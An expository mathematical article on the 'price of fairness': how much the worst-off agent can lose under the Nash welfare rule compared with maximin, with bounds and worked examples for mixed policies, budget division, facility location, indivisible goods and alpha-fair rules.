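With ten agents, a loss ratio of 5 requires r to be at least 9, a ratio of 9 requires at least 81, and a ratio of 9.9 requires at least 891. In the example, the other nine agents have exactly 891 times as much as agent 1, so no ten-agent problem reaches 9.9 with less inequality by this measure.

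Some models exclude such extremes. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) assume that every reward lies between two positive limits, and they call the ratio of the upper limit to the lower one the condition number. No agent's value can then exceed another's by more than this factor, so r cannot exceed it either. With ten agents, a condition number of 100 keeps the loss ratio below 9.2, and one of 10 keeps it below 5.3. Mandal and Gan's version with ten agents and d = 0.01 has a condition number of 10²⁰.

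For the loss ratio to come close to n, the losing agent's personal best must also be only slightly above the maximin value. The Nash policy guarantees the agent at least 1/n of its personal best, so with ten agents and a loss ratio of 9.9, that best is at most 10/9.9 times the maximin value, or about 1% more. In the example, agent 1's personal best is 0.01 and everyone else's is 1. Multiplying agent 1's values by 100 would make the personal bests equal and leave the Nash policy unchanged, but the loss ratio would fall from 9.9 to just under 5.

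## What if every agent's values are put on the same scale?

The loss ratio comes close to n only when the losing agent's personal best is tiny compared with everyone else's. If all agents have the same personal best, the largest possible loss ratio falls from n to n²/(2n − 1), which is slightly more than n/2.

Dividing each agent's values by its personal best puts all agents on the same scale in any problem where every personal best is above zero. A value of 0.3 means that an agent gets 30% of its personal best. The worst-off agent is then the one that gets the smallest fraction of its personal best.

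In the previous section's ten-agent example with d = 0.01, only action b gives agent 1 anything, and the other nine agents much prefer action a. Multiplying agent 1's values by 100 puts all ten agents on the same scale.

| | Original values | Equal-scale values |
|---|---|---|
| How often the Nash policy plays b | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| How often the maximin policy plays b | 100% | 50.3% |
| Agent 1's value under the Nash policy | 0.00101 | 0.101 |
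| Agent 1's value under the maximin policy | 0.01 | 0.503 |
| Loss ratio | 9.9 | 4.97 |

The Nash policy is the same in both columns and gives agent 1 about a tenth of its personal best. The ratio halves because the maximin policy changes. With the original values, maximin always plays b, which gives agent 1 its personal best and leaves the other nine with 1% of theirs. On the equal scale, it plays b about half the time, and every agent gets about half of its personal best.

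### Deriving the bound

Let m be the maximin value on the equal scale. No agent can get more than 1, so in the sum-of-ratios inequality each of the other n − 1 agents has a ratio of at least m. That leaves the worst-off agent with

loss ratio ≤ n − (n − 1)m

The Nash policy also gives every agent at least 1/n of its personal best, which is now simply 1/n. Dividing m by a number no smaller than 1/n gives

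loss ratio ≤ nm

As m increases, n − (n − 1)m falls and nm rises. They are equal when m = n/(2n − 1), and at that point both are n²/(2n − 1). For any other m, one of them is smaller, so

**loss ratio ≤ n²/(2n − 1)**

With ten agents, the limit is 2 when m is 0.2 and 1.9 when m is 0.9. It peaks at 5.26 when m is 10/19, where maximin guarantees every agent about 53% of its personal best. If m is small, the worst-off agent has little to lose, because the Nash policy already guarantees it a tenth of its personal best. If m is close to 1, the maximin policy gives every agent nearly its personal best, so the Nash policy can't leave anyone far below that.

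Bertsimas and colleagues proved this limit in 2012 as a special case of a theorem about a family of welfare rules. They state it as a maximum percentage loss for the worst-off agent of 1 − (2n − 1)/n², which equals (1 − 1/n)², the square of the limit that applies without a common scale.

| Agents | Largest ratio, any scale | Largest ratio, equal scale | Largest percentage loss, equal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
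| 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 2.29 | 56.25% |
| 10 | 10 | 5.26 | 81% |
| 100 | 100 | 50.25 | 98.01% |

When all agents' values are on the same scale, the limit exceeds n/2 by 1/3 for two agents and by just over 1/4 for many. A common scale therefore roughly halves the worst case, but it still grows in proportion to the number of agents.

### An example that reaches the bound

No problem quite reaches the general bound of n, but some have a loss ratio of exactly n²/(2n − 1). Bertsimas and colleagues construct these problems from a single resource that some agents use more efficiently than others.

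Suppose n agents share a budget of 1. Each of the first n − 1 agents needs 1/n of the budget to get one unit of value, and the last agent needs the whole budget. Each agent's value is capped at 1, so every agent's personal best is 1.

The Nash policy gives each of the first n − 1 agents a value of 1. This costs (n − 1)/n, and the remaining 1/n of the budget gives the last agent a value of 1/n. To confirm that no alternative has a larger product, add up the ratios for any alternative with values W₁, …, Wₙ:

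W₁ + … + Wₙ₋₁ + nWₙ

The ratios add up to exactly n times the alternative's cost. No alternative can cost more than 1, so the sum is at most n.

Maximin gives everyone the same value m, which takes a total of (n − 1)m/n + m. Setting this total equal to 1 gives m = n/(2n − 1), and dividing m by the last agent's Nash value of 1/n gives a loss ratio of n²/(2n − 1).

With four agents, maximising Nash welfare gives values of (1, 1, 1, 1/4) and maximin gives everyone 4/7, so the worst-off agent gets 16/7 times as much under maximin. With ten agents, switching from Nash welfare to maximin raises the worst-off agent's value from 0.1 to about 0.53 and lowers each of the other nine from 1 to the same level.

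Rescaling lowers the largest possible loss, but it can increase the loss in a particular problem. Suppose the last agent's values in this example were originally n times as large. The Nash and maximin policies would then both give every agent 1, so the worst-off agent would lose nothing under Nash. Dividing the last agent's values by its personal best of n raises the loss ratio from 1 to n²/(2n − 1).

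### When a common scale makes sense

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) distinguishes two uses of numerical values. If the numbers only represent each agent's preferences among the options, their units are arbitrary, so it is harmless to assume that every agent's highest value is the same. If the numbers measure life-years, minutes of delay or money, they already allow comparisons between agents, and rescaling would distort those comparisons. For example, if a transplant could give one patient at most one extra year of life and another at most twenty, rescaling would make the first patient's one year count as much as the second's twenty.

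Rescaling can also change which agent is worst off. In the two-action example from the first section, action A gives the agents (1, 10) and action B gives them (4, 4). Their personal bests are 4 and 10, so on the equal scale A gives (0.25, 1) and B gives (1, 0.4). The Nash policy still takes A a third of the time, which gives the agents 0.75 and 0.6. In the original units, agent 1 was worse off, with 3 to agent 2's 6, but on the equal scale agent 2 is worse off.

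Equal-scale maximin takes A four ninths of the time. Each agent then gets two thirds of its personal best, and the loss ratio is 10/9 instead of 4/3. In the original units, agent 1 gets about 2.67 from this policy, less than the 3 it gets from the Nash policy.

For two agents, equal-scale maximin is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a 1975 alternative to Nash's bargaining solution. It gives both agents the largest possible equal fraction of their personal bests. Like the Nash rule, it doesn't depend on the units used for each agent's values. But it does depend on each agent's personal best, and an option that nobody would choose can change that best.

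Suppose a third action, C, gives the agents (5, 0). Adding C doesn't change the Nash policy, because the ratios for C add up to only 5/3. Equal-scale maximin doesn't use C either, but C raises agent 1's personal best from 4 to 5. As a result, equal-scale maximin takes A one third of the time, as the Nash policy does, and the loss disappears. Nash's requirement that removing unchosen options should change nothing rules out this kind of dependence on an unused action.

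### When personal bests differ

For values that should keep their original units, the same derivation gives a limit that depends on how unequal the personal bests are. If agent k is worst off under the Nash policy and Bᵢ is agent i's personal best, the loss ratio is at most nm/Bₖ. It is also at most n minus the sum of m/Bᵢ over the other agents. Combining the two limits as before, and allowing for the possibility that agent k has the smallest personal best, b, gives

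loss ratio ≤ n² ÷ (n − 1 + b/B₁ + … + b/Bₙ)

The fractions add up to n when all the personal bests are equal, so the limit is n²/(2n − 1). If one agent's personal best is much smaller than everyone else's, the fractions add up to little more than 1 and the limit is close to n. With ten agents, the limit is 6.9 if one agent's personal best is half of everyone else's, and about 9.2 if it is a tenth.

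This limit is the smallest possible for any given list of personal bests. The shared-budget example reaches it when each agent's value is capped at its personal best, the agent with the smallest personal best needs 1/b of the budget per unit of value, and every other agent i needs 1/(nBᵢ) per unit.

Bertsimas and colleagues' air traffic study shows the practical effect of the choice of units. They used data on about 4,000 flights by four airlines on each of two days of bad weather, and measured the delay saved in flight minutes and, separately, in passenger minutes.

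| Day and unit | Smallest saving, Nash | Smallest saving, maximin | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2005, flight minutes | 892.5 | 967.5 | 1.08 |
| 27 July 2006, flight minutes | 735 | 787.5 | 1.07 |
| 13 May 2005, thousands of passenger minutes | 75.9 | 99.5 | 1.31 |
| 27 July 2006, thousands of passenger minutes | 61.8 | 81.6 | 1.32 |

When measured in flight minutes, the four airlines' personal bests were almost equal without any rescaling, so the limit is about 16/7, or 2.29. When measured in passenger minutes, two airlines had personal bests about 1.6 times as large as the other two, because they carried more passengers per flight, and this raises the limit to 2.56. The actual losses were far below the limit in both cases.

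The Nash policy saved each airline almost the same number of flight minutes whether the calculation used flight minutes or passenger minutes. On the first day, for example, the passenger minutes saved were about 85 times the flight minutes saved for two of the airlines and about 136 times for the other two. The second multiple is 1.6 times the first, which matches the ratio of the airlines' passenger loads. The loss ratio rose because maximin shifted savings towards the airlines with emptier planes when the calculation used passenger minutes.

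### Dividing a budget among approved projects

In some models, all agents' values are on the same scale from the start. In Tang and colleagues' budget-division model, for example, the most any agent can get is the whole budget, spent on projects it approves of.

Tang and colleagues proved that the Nash rule always gives the worst-off agent at least 2/n − 1/n² of the maximin value, which equals the equal-scale bound of (2n − 1)/n². They also found a problem in which the worst-off agent gets exactly 2/n of the maximin value, where n − 1 agents approve only of project 1 and the remaining agent approves only of project 2. Maximin splits the budget evenly, so everyone gets 1/2. The Nash rule divides it in proportion to the number of supporters, so the lone agent gets 1/n.

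The largest possible loss ratio in budget division is therefore at least n/2 and at most n²/(2n − 1). With ten agents, these bounds are 5 and about 5.26. A short argument proves that the ratio is exactly n/2.

The argument uses the ratios adding up to exactly n for every option that the Nash policy mixes. Here the options are projects, and spending the whole budget on one project gives its supporters 1 and everyone else 0. So for every project that the Nash rule funds, the sum of 1/Vᵢ over its supporters is n.

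Let agent k be the worst off. If Vₖ is 1, everyone has their personal best and nobody loses anything. Otherwise, some money goes to a project that agent k doesn't approve of. The sum of 1/Vᵢ over that project's supporters is n, and agent k is not among them, so the sum over all agents is at least n + 1/Vₖ. The maximin value is at most n divided by this sum, by the harmonic-mean limit from the second section. Dividing by Vₖ gives

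loss ratio ≤ n ÷ (nVₖ + 1)

The Nash rule gives every agent at least 1/n, so nVₖ + 1 is at least 2 and the loss ratio is at most n/2.

*Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) gives an example with seven agents and three projects. The Nash rule spends 2/3 of the budget on project a, 1/12 on b and 1/4 on c. Maximin spends half on a and half on c.

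| Number of agents | Approved projects | Value under Nash | Value under maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | a and b | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 | b and c | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | c | 1/4 | 1/2 |

For project c, the sum of 1/Vᵢ over its two supporters is 3 + 4 = 7, which equals the number of agents. The sums for a and b are also 7. The agent that approves only of c is worst off, with a value of 1/4, and its loss ratio is 2. The upper limit on the loss ratio for a worst-off agent with that value is 7 ÷ (7/4 + 1), or about 2.5.

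Agents in this model can't exaggerate how much they care, but they can hide an approval. If the agent that approves of b and c reports only b, maximin gives each project a third of the budget, and the agent's true value rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Under the Nash rule, the same false report raises it from 1/3 to 3/7. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen proved that a false report can at most double an agent's value under the Nash rule. Under the egalitarian version of maximin, the largest possible gain grows in proportion to the number of projects. Their comparison of the main rules covers manipulation, efficiency and fairness to groups, but not the loss to the worst-off agent.

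Random priority guarantees the worst-off agent the same share of the maximin value as the Nash rule does. Random priority takes the agents in a random order. The first agent narrows the choice to the projects it approves of, each later agent narrows it further where possible, and the final budget is the average over all orders.

Tang and colleagues prove that random priority guarantees exactly 2/n of the maximin value by considering two cases. Every agent has a 1/n chance of going first, which is worth at least 1/n to it. If the maximin value is at most 1/2, this chance alone guarantees 2/n of it. If the maximin value is above 1/2, any two agents must approve of some project in common, because otherwise they could not both get more than half the budget. An agent that goes second therefore also gets its personal best, so every agent has at least a 2/n chance of getting it. Tang and colleagues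 note that no efficient method of computing random priority was known, unlike for the Nash rule.

No rule that satisfies Unanimous Fair Share can guarantee more than 2/n. In the two-project problem, this requirement entitles the n − 1 like-minded agents to (n − 1)/n of the budget, which leaves at most 1/n for the other agent. The Nash rule's guarantee is therefore the best possible under this requirement.

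Some rules that satisfy the requirement do much worse. Under uncoordinated equal shares, each agent controls 1/n of the budget and divides it evenly among the projects it approves of. Suppose all agents approve of one common project, and each also approves of a great many projects that no other agent approves of. The Nash rule and maximin both spend everything on the common project, so everyone gets 1. Uncoordinated equal shares puts almost all the money into the other projects, so each agent gets little more than 1/n.

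### Placing a facility on a line

The exact limit is also n/2 when a town chooses where to build a facility on a street of length 1. Lam, Aziz and Walsh (2023), in *Nash Welfare and Facility Location*, define an agent's value as 1 minus its distance from the facility. Every agent therefore has the same highest possible value, 1, which it gets when the facility is at its own location.

The sum-of-ratios inequality still holds even though the decision-maker chooses one location and doesn't randomise. The proof only needs the fact that placing the facility at the average of two locations gives every agent at least the average of its values at those two locations.

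The argument for the n/2 limit starts with the two agents at the ends of the group. Wherever the facility is between them, their distances from it add up to the distance between them, so the sum of their values is constant. Maximin places the facility halfway between them, where each gets m, so the sum is always 2m.

Under the Nash rule, one of the two end agents is worst off. Let v be its value and w the value of the agent at the other end, so that v + w = 2m. Moving the facility slightly towards the worst-off agent raises that agent's value at a proportional rate of 1/v. Some of the other n − 1 agents lose, but none of those has a value below w, so their combined proportional loss is at most (n − 1)/w. The Nash location already maximises the product, so the gain can't exceed the losses:

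1/v ≤ (n − 1)/w

Hence w is at most (n − 1)v, so 2m is at most nv, and the loss ratio m/v is at most n/2.

Lam and colleagues' own proof instead shows that moving an agent in one direction never moves the Nash location in the other. The Nash location is therefore furthest from the midpoint when all but one of the agents live at the same end, and Lam and colleagues calculate the loss for that case.

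Suppose nine agents live at one end of the street and the tenth lives at the other. The Nash rule places the facility a tenth of the way along the street from the nine, which gives each of them 0.9 and the tenth agent 0.1. The midpoint gives everyone 0.5, so the loss ratio is 5.

If the tenth agent lives halfway along the street instead, the Nash rule places the facility beside the nine. The tenth agent then gets 0.5, whereas maximin would give it 0.75. The loss ratio is only 1.5, however many more agents join the nine. In general, if the agents' homes span a distance D of less than 1, the loss ratio is at most (1 − D/2)/(1 − D), whatever the number of agents.

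The sum rule places the facility at the median agent's home. With two agents at one end of the street and one at the other, this leaves the lone agent with nothing, so its loss has no limit. Lam and colleagues also consider a rule that places the facility at the middle of the street if agents live on both sides of the middle, and otherwise at the home nearest the middle. Under this rule, agents can't gain by misreporting where they live, and the loss ratio is never more than 3/2, the smallest limit for any rule that prevents such gains. However, the product of the agents' values can be smaller than under the Nash rule by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of agents.

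Giving every agent the same personal best leaves open where zero should be. If an agent's value were 2 minus its distance from the facility, all the personal bests would still be equal, and dividing by them would not change the loss ratio. But the agent furthest from the facility would always get at least 1, and maximin would give the worst-off agent at most 2 − D/2. With a hundred agents, 99 at one end of the street and one at the other, the loss ratio would fall from 50 to 1.5.

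## What happens when options cannot be mixed?

Without mixing, the worst-off agent's loss has no upper limit, even with only two agents. Suppose option A gives the agents (1, 10,000) and option B gives them (99, 99). The products are 10,000 and 9,801, so the Nash rule picks A, and agent 1 gets 1. Maximin picks B, where agent 1 gets 99 times as much.

The proof that the loss ratio stays below n relies on small steps from the Nash policy towards another policy, which are impossible when options cannot be mixed. If mixing were allowed, A would not have the largest product, because choosing B 1% of the time would give the agents expected values of 1.98 and about 9,901, almost doubling the product. The Nash policy would then choose each option about half the time, giving agent 1 about 49.99. The maximin policy would still always choose B, so the loss ratio would be only 1.98.

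For any number K above 1, let option A give (1, K² + 1) and option B give (K, K). The Nash rule picks A, maximin picks B, and the loss ratio is K. Adding agents who get the same large value from both options changes neither choice, so the loss ratio has no upper bound with two or more agents.

Part of the sum-of-ratios inequality survives. If the V's are the agents' values under the Nash policy and the W's are their values under any alternative, then

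(W₁/V₁) × (W₂/V₂) × … × (Wₙ/Vₙ) ≤ 1

because the Nash policy has the largest product. With mixing, the average of these ratios is at most 1. Without it, only their geometric mean is. One agent's ratio can therefore be 99 as long as the other ratios multiply to 1/99 or less.

If no option gives any agent more than M, and the maximin value is m, the loss ratio is at most (M/m)ⁿ⁻¹, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. Suppose option B gives each of ten agents 1, while option A gives nine of them 2 and the tenth slightly more than 1/512. The product is larger under A because doubling nine values multiplies it by 512, which slightly outweighs the tenth agent's loss of about 99.8%. If the decision-maker could mix A and B, the loss ratio would be about 5.

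Putting the agents on the same scale doesn't help either. If the first example also had an option C that gives (10,000, 0), both agents would have a personal best of 10,000. Neither rule would pick C, because it leaves one agent with nothing, so the loss ratio would still be 99. With mixing, the ratio could be at most 4/3 for two agents on the same scale.

### Two agents and indivisible goods

Most research on options that cannot be mixed concerns indivisible goods, such as furniture or jewellery. Celine and colleagues assume that an agent's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the goods in it, and that each agent values all the goods together at 1, so every agent's personal best is 1.

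In this setting, the loss is limited when there are two agents. The following example has the same form as the one Celine and colleagues use to show how large it can be:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The Nash rule gives agent 1 the first two goods and agent 2 the third, so their values are 1 and 0.34, with a product of 0.34. Maximin gives good 2 to agent 2 instead, which leaves both agents with 0.58 but lowers the product to 0.3364. The loss ratio is 0.58/0.34, or about 1.71. Celine and colleagues adjust the numbers to bring this ratio arbitrarily close to 1.755.

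They also prove that it can't exceed 2. Let m be the smaller value under the maximin allocation and M the larger. If M were below 1/2, each agent would value its own bundle at less than 1/2 and the other bundle at more than 1/2, so swapping bundles would raise the smallest value. Hence M is at least 1/2. Let x be the larger value under the Nash allocation and y the smaller. The product xy is at least mM, so

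m/y ≤ x/M ≤ 1 ÷ (1/2) = 2

A slightly longer argument shows that the exact limit for two agents is 1.755. The gap between 1.755 and 2 remained in later work, and Celine (2025), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in the Allocation of Indivisible Goods*, still gives the figure as about 2.

Let L be the loss ratio m/y, and suppose that L is above 1. The inequality above gives M ≤ x/L. If the agents swapped their maximin bundles, their values would be 1 − m and 1 − M. The swap can't raise the smaller value above m, so 1 − M ≤ m, and therefore 1 − m ≤ M. Each agent therefore values each maximin bundle at no more than M, which is at most x/L.

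Now take the agent that gets x under the Nash allocation, and sort its goods into two parts according to which maximin bundle they belong to. Each part is worth at most x/L to this agent. If the first part makes up a fraction t of x, then both t and 1 − t are at most 1/L, so

t(1 − t) ≥ (1/L)(1 − 1/L)

The Nash allocation has the largest product, so the product can't rise if this agent keeps only the first part and the other agent takes everything else. The other agent must therefore value "everything else" at no more than y/t. In the same way, it must value everything outside the second part at no more than y/(1 − t). These two values add up to 1 + y, because together they count all the goods once and the other agent's own bundle a second time. So

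1 + y ≤ y/t + y/(1 − t) = y ÷ (t(1 − t))

which means that t(1 − t) is at most y/(1 + y). Since y equals m/L and m is at most 1/L, y is at most 1/L², and y/(1 + y) is at most 1/(L² + 1). Combining the two limits on t(1 − t) gives

L(L − 1)² ≤ 1

The largest L that satisfies this is about 1.755, the same number that the examples approach.

### Three or more agents

With a third agent, the loss again has no limit. Celine and colleagues prove this with three goods and a small number ε. When ε is 0.01, the values are:

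| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0.32833 | 0.005 | 0.66667 |
| Agent 3 | 0.99495 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

Agent 1 must get good 1, since otherwise it has nothing. Agents 2 and 3 must then get one of the other goods each, which leaves two possible allocations:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good 2 to agent 2, good 3 to agent 3 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.000025 |
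| Good 3 to agent 2, good 2 to agent 3 | 1 | 0.66667 | 0.00005 | 0.000033 |

Maximin chooses the first allocation and the Nash rule chooses the second, so the loss ratio is 100. In general, the ratio is 1/ε. Celine and colleagues extend the example to more agents by adding agents who each want only one good, which nobody else wants.

If we multiply agent 2's and agent 3's values by 20,000, the choice for these two agents is effectively between (100, 100) and about (13,333, 1), which resembles the opening example. Scaling each agent's total value to 1 doesn't prevent this, because most of agent 3's total comes from good 1, which it can't have and which doesn't affect the choice between the two allocations.

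The Nash rule protects the total value much better than the smallest value. Bei, Lu and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* that the largest possible total exceeds the Nash total by at most a factor proportional to n. In the three-agent example, the Nash allocation has the larger total of the two, about 1.67 against 1.01.

If the decision-maker can hold a lottery over allocations, the loss ratio for three agents on an equal scale is at most 9/5. In this example it is about 1.004. The Nash policy assigns good 1 to agent 1 or agent 3 by coin toss and gives the other two goods to agent 2. The agents' expected values are 0.5, 0.672 and 0.497, and the maximin policy raises the smallest of these only to 0.499.

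Even without lotteries, the loss disappears if every agent values every good at either 0 or 1. Lin, Wu and Zhou (2025) note in *When Maximum Nash Welfare Becomes Strongly Fair* that the Nash rule is then equivalent to leximin. Leximin is a version of maximin that first makes the smallest value as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.

### When each good is small

Moving one good from one agent to another changes each agent's utility by only a small fraction if the good is a small part of what each has. The factor-of-n bound should then hold approximately, and an inequality that Lin and colleagues use for a different purpose makes this precise.

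Let vᵢ(g) be agent i's value for good g, and suppose that agent j holds g under the Nash allocation. Giving g to agent i instead can't raise the product, so

vᵢ(g) ÷ (Vᵢ + vᵢ(g)) ≤ vⱼ(g)/Vⱼ

Suppose that no agent values any single good at more than a fraction δ of its own Nash bundle. The denominator on the left is then at most (1 + δ)Vᵢ, and therefore

vᵢ(g)/Vᵢ ≤ (1 + δ) × vⱼ(g)/Vⱼ

Now take any other allocation and add up this inequality over all the goods, where i is the agent that gets the good in the new allocation. The left-hand sides add up to W₁/V₁ + … + Wₙ/Vₙ. On the right, the goods in each agent's Nash bundle contribute exactly 1 before the factor of 1 + δ, so the total is (1 + δ)n. Hence

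**W₁/V₁ + … + Wₙ/Vₙ ≤ (1 + δ)n**

and the loss ratio is below (1 + δ)n. One person wanted to divide an inheritance of about 1,400 goods with nine siblings. If none of the ten valued any item at more than a tenth of their own Nash bundle, the loss ratio would be below 11. In the three-agent example, by contrast, agent 3 values good 1 at almost 20,000 times its Nash bundle, so the inequality gives no useful limit.

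A related guarantee holds however large the goods are. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) proved that the Nash allocation is envy-free up to one good. This means that if an agent prefers another agent's bundle to its own, removing some single good from that bundle would end the preference. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) proved that, among rules that maximise a continuous, increasing function of the agents' values, only the Nash rule always guarantees this. It remains the only such rule even if the guarantee is weakened to allow the removal of any fixed number of goods.

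This guarantee compares bundles by the envious agent's own values, so it puts no limit on the loss ratio. In the three-agent example, each agent gets one good, and removing that good leaves an empty bundle, which nobody envies. Every allocation that gives each agent one good therefore meets the guarantee.

### Expected values and actual outcomes

Lotteries restore the bound only for expected values. In the three-agent example, the coin toss gives agents 1 and 3 about 0.5 each in expectation, but the loser gets nothing. The maximin allocation without a lottery gives every agent at least 0.005 for certain. An agent that needs some minimum amount may prefer that certainty.

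In the opening example, the Nash policy with mixing gives agent 1 about 50 in expectation, but agent 1 still has a roughly even chance of ending up with 1, which is what it would get without mixing. This risk matters less if the same decision recurs many times, because a decision-maker can alternate between A and B and give agent 1 an average of 50 without a lottery. Caragiannis and colleagues considered one-off divisions, such as inheritances, and judged lotteries "hardly appropriate" for them.

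The gain from mixing also depends on multiplying the agents' expected values. If the policy instead maximised the average of the product across possible outcomes, a lottery between A and B would score between 9,801 and 10,000, so always choosing A would be best and the loss ratio would return to 99.

Products of zero are more common without lotteries. If there are fewer goods than agents, every allocation leaves someone with nothing, so all products are zero. Caragiannis and colleagues handle this by first finding the largest group of agents who can all get something, then maximising the product of their values. The agents outside the group get nothing, but this doesn't count as a loss because the maximin value is also zero.

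If only one allocation gives everyone something, the Nash rule and maximin must both choose it, however much more other agents would get under a different one. *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules* (Celine, Suksompong and Yuen, 2024) gives an example with ten agents. In the only allocation where everyone gets something, the first agent gets 10 and the other nine get 1 each. In another allocation, one agent gets nothing, two get 10 each and the other seven get 9 each. Both rules choose the first allocation, so the loss ratio is 1.

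### The maximin share

Research on indivisible goods often uses a different benchmark with a similar name, the maximin share. This is the value an agent could secure by dividing the goods into n bundles and choosing last. The agent would make its least valuable bundle as good as possible, because that might be the one left over.

Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the Nash rule gives every agent at least

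2 ÷ (1 + √(4n − 3))

of its maximin share, and that no larger fraction would be correct for all problems. The guarantee is about 62% for two agents, 50% for three, 25% for thirteen and just under 10% for a hundred. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

The maximin share depends only on the agent's own values, whereas the maximin value depends on everyone's, so the loss relative to the maximin share can be limited even when the loss ratio is unlimited. In the three-agent example, agent 3 would have to put one good in each bundle, so its maximin share is its value for the good it likes least, 0.00005. The Nash rule gives it exactly that. Maximin gives it 100 times as much, which is possible only because agent 2 can take the good that agent 3 likes least.

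The opposite can also happen. The worst case that Caragiannis and colleagues construct for three agents has five goods. Agent 1 values one good at 1, two heavy goods at just under 2 each and two light goods at just under 0.5 each. Agents 2 and 3 each value only one heavy good, at 2/3, and one light good, at 1/3.

The Nash rule gives agents 2 and 3 the goods they want and leaves agent 1 with the remaining good, so everyone gets 1. Agent 1 could divide the goods into three bundles worth almost 2 each, by putting each heavy good in its own bundle and the other three goods together, so it gets only about half its maximin share. But agents 2 and 3 can never get more than 1, so the maximin value is also 1 and the loss ratio is 1.

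Maximin can leave an agent far below its maximin share. Lin and colleagues give an example in which two agents divide identical items. If there are 22 items, which agent 1 values at 1 each and agent 2 at 10 each, leximin gives agent 1 twenty items and agent 2 two, so both get a value of 20. Agent 2's maximin share is eleven items, worth 110 to it, so it gets only 18% of its share. The Nash rule gives each agent eleven items, which is the full maximin share for both, but agent 1's value falls from 20 under maximin to 11, a loss ratio of about 1.82.

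The Nash rule's guarantee improves when each agent has only two possible values for a good. Lin and colleagues proved that the rule then gives everyone at least two thirds of their maximin share, however many agents there are. With three possible values, the guarantee is no better than in general. Other methods guarantee a larger fraction of the maximin share than the Nash rule does. Lin and colleagues cite recent work showing that some allocation always gives every agent at least 7/9 of their share.

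Actual divisions rarely come close to the worst case. Spliddit, a non-profit website, asked each user to spread 1,000 points over the goods and adopted the Nash rule in May 2016. Caragiannis and colleagues applied the rule to 1,281 divisions from the site, each with 2 to 10 people and 3 to 93 goods. Everyone got their full maximin share in more than 95% of the divisions, and nobody got less than three quarters of their share in any of them.

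Those figures compare each person's result only with that person's own maximin share, so they don't measure the loss ratio. *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2019) reports a test that compares values between people. An allocation is equitable up to one good if, whenever one person has more than another, removing some single good from the first person's share would leave them with no more than the second. The Nash allocation passed this test in over 94% of 914 Spliddit divisions, while leximin always passes. More than 80% of these divisions had three people and six goods, so one good could easily be half of what a person received. An allocation could therefore pass even if its worst-off person had far less than under maximin.

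## How does the loss change under other welfare rules, or when some agents count for more?

The sum rule, the Nash rule and maximin belong to one family of welfare rules, which differ in how much priority they give to agents with low values. If policies can be mixed, the worst-off agent's loss has no upper limit under any rule in the family that gives these agents less priority than the Nash rule. The limit falls quickly under rules that give them more priority. With ten agents, the limit is 10 under the Nash rule and about 2.1 under a rule only moderately closer to maximin.

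### The alpha-fair family

An alpha-fair rule has one parameter, α, which can be zero or any positive number. The rule maximises

(V₁^(1−α) + … + Vₙ^(1−α)) ÷ (1 − α)

or, when α = 1, log V₁ + … + log Vₙ. Setting α to 0 gives the sum rule and setting it to 1 gives the Nash rule. At α = 2, the rule minimises 1/V₁ + … + 1/Vₙ. As α grows, the smallest value increasingly determines the result, and the choice approaches maximin. Bertsimas and colleagues trace the family to work by the economist Anthony Atkinson in 1970, and call α the inequality aversion parameter.

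*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) interprets α as an exchange rate between agents. If one agent has r times as much as another, a small gain for the poorer agent offsets a loss r^α times as large for the richer one. When r = 9, the rate is 1 under the sum rule, 3 at α = 0.5, 9 under the Nash rule and 81 at α = 2.

Suppose a tutor has 18 hours to divide among four pupils. Pupil 1 needs nine hours to gain each mark, and the others need one hour each. Giving pupil 1 another mark therefore takes nine marks from the others, so the tutor should stop moving hours when the exchange rate r^α equals 9, where r is each other pupil's marks divided by pupil 1's. Each of the other pupils then gains 81 times as many marks as pupil 1 at α = 0.5, nine times as many under the Nash rule (α = 1), and three times as many at α = 2.

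| Rule | Pupil 1 | Each other pupil | Total | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (α = 0) | 0 | 6 | 18 | no limit |
| α = 0.5 | 0.07 | 5.79 | 17.4 | 21 |
| Nash (α = 1) | 0.5 | 4.5 | 14 | 3 |
| α = 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Maximin | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 1 |

The loss ratio here compares the maximin value with the smallest value any agent gets under each rule. Under the sum rule, only the total matters, so the three quicker pupils could also divide the 18 hours unequally.

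Kim and colleagues write the same family as generalised p-means, where p is 1 − α. The best policy can change greatly with p, and decision-makers may not agree on which p to use. Kim and colleagues therefore compute small sets of policies, called portfolios, that contain a nearly optimal policy for every p up to 1.

### The worst loss for each value of alpha

The proof of the factor-of-n bound needs only one change. If the V's are the agents' values under an alpha-fair policy, a small step towards any alternative with values W₁, …, Wₙ can't raise welfare. The contribution of agent i to welfare changes at an initial rate of (Wᵢ − Vᵢ)/Vᵢ^α, so

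**(W₁ − V₁)/V₁^α + … + (Wₙ − Vₙ)/Vₙ^α ≤ 0**

Each term is the agent's percentage change multiplied by Vᵢ^(1−α). Under the Nash rule (α = 1), this multiplier is 1, so everyone's percentage changes count equally. A richer agent's percentage changes count for more when α is below 1 and for less when α is above 1.

Now let the alternative be the maximin policy, which gives every agent at least m. Choose units in which the worst-off agent gets 1 under the alpha-fair policy, and suppose that the other agents each get y. The inequality then becomes

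loss ratio ≤ (1 + (n − 1)y^(1−α)) ÷ (1 + (n − 1)y^(−α))

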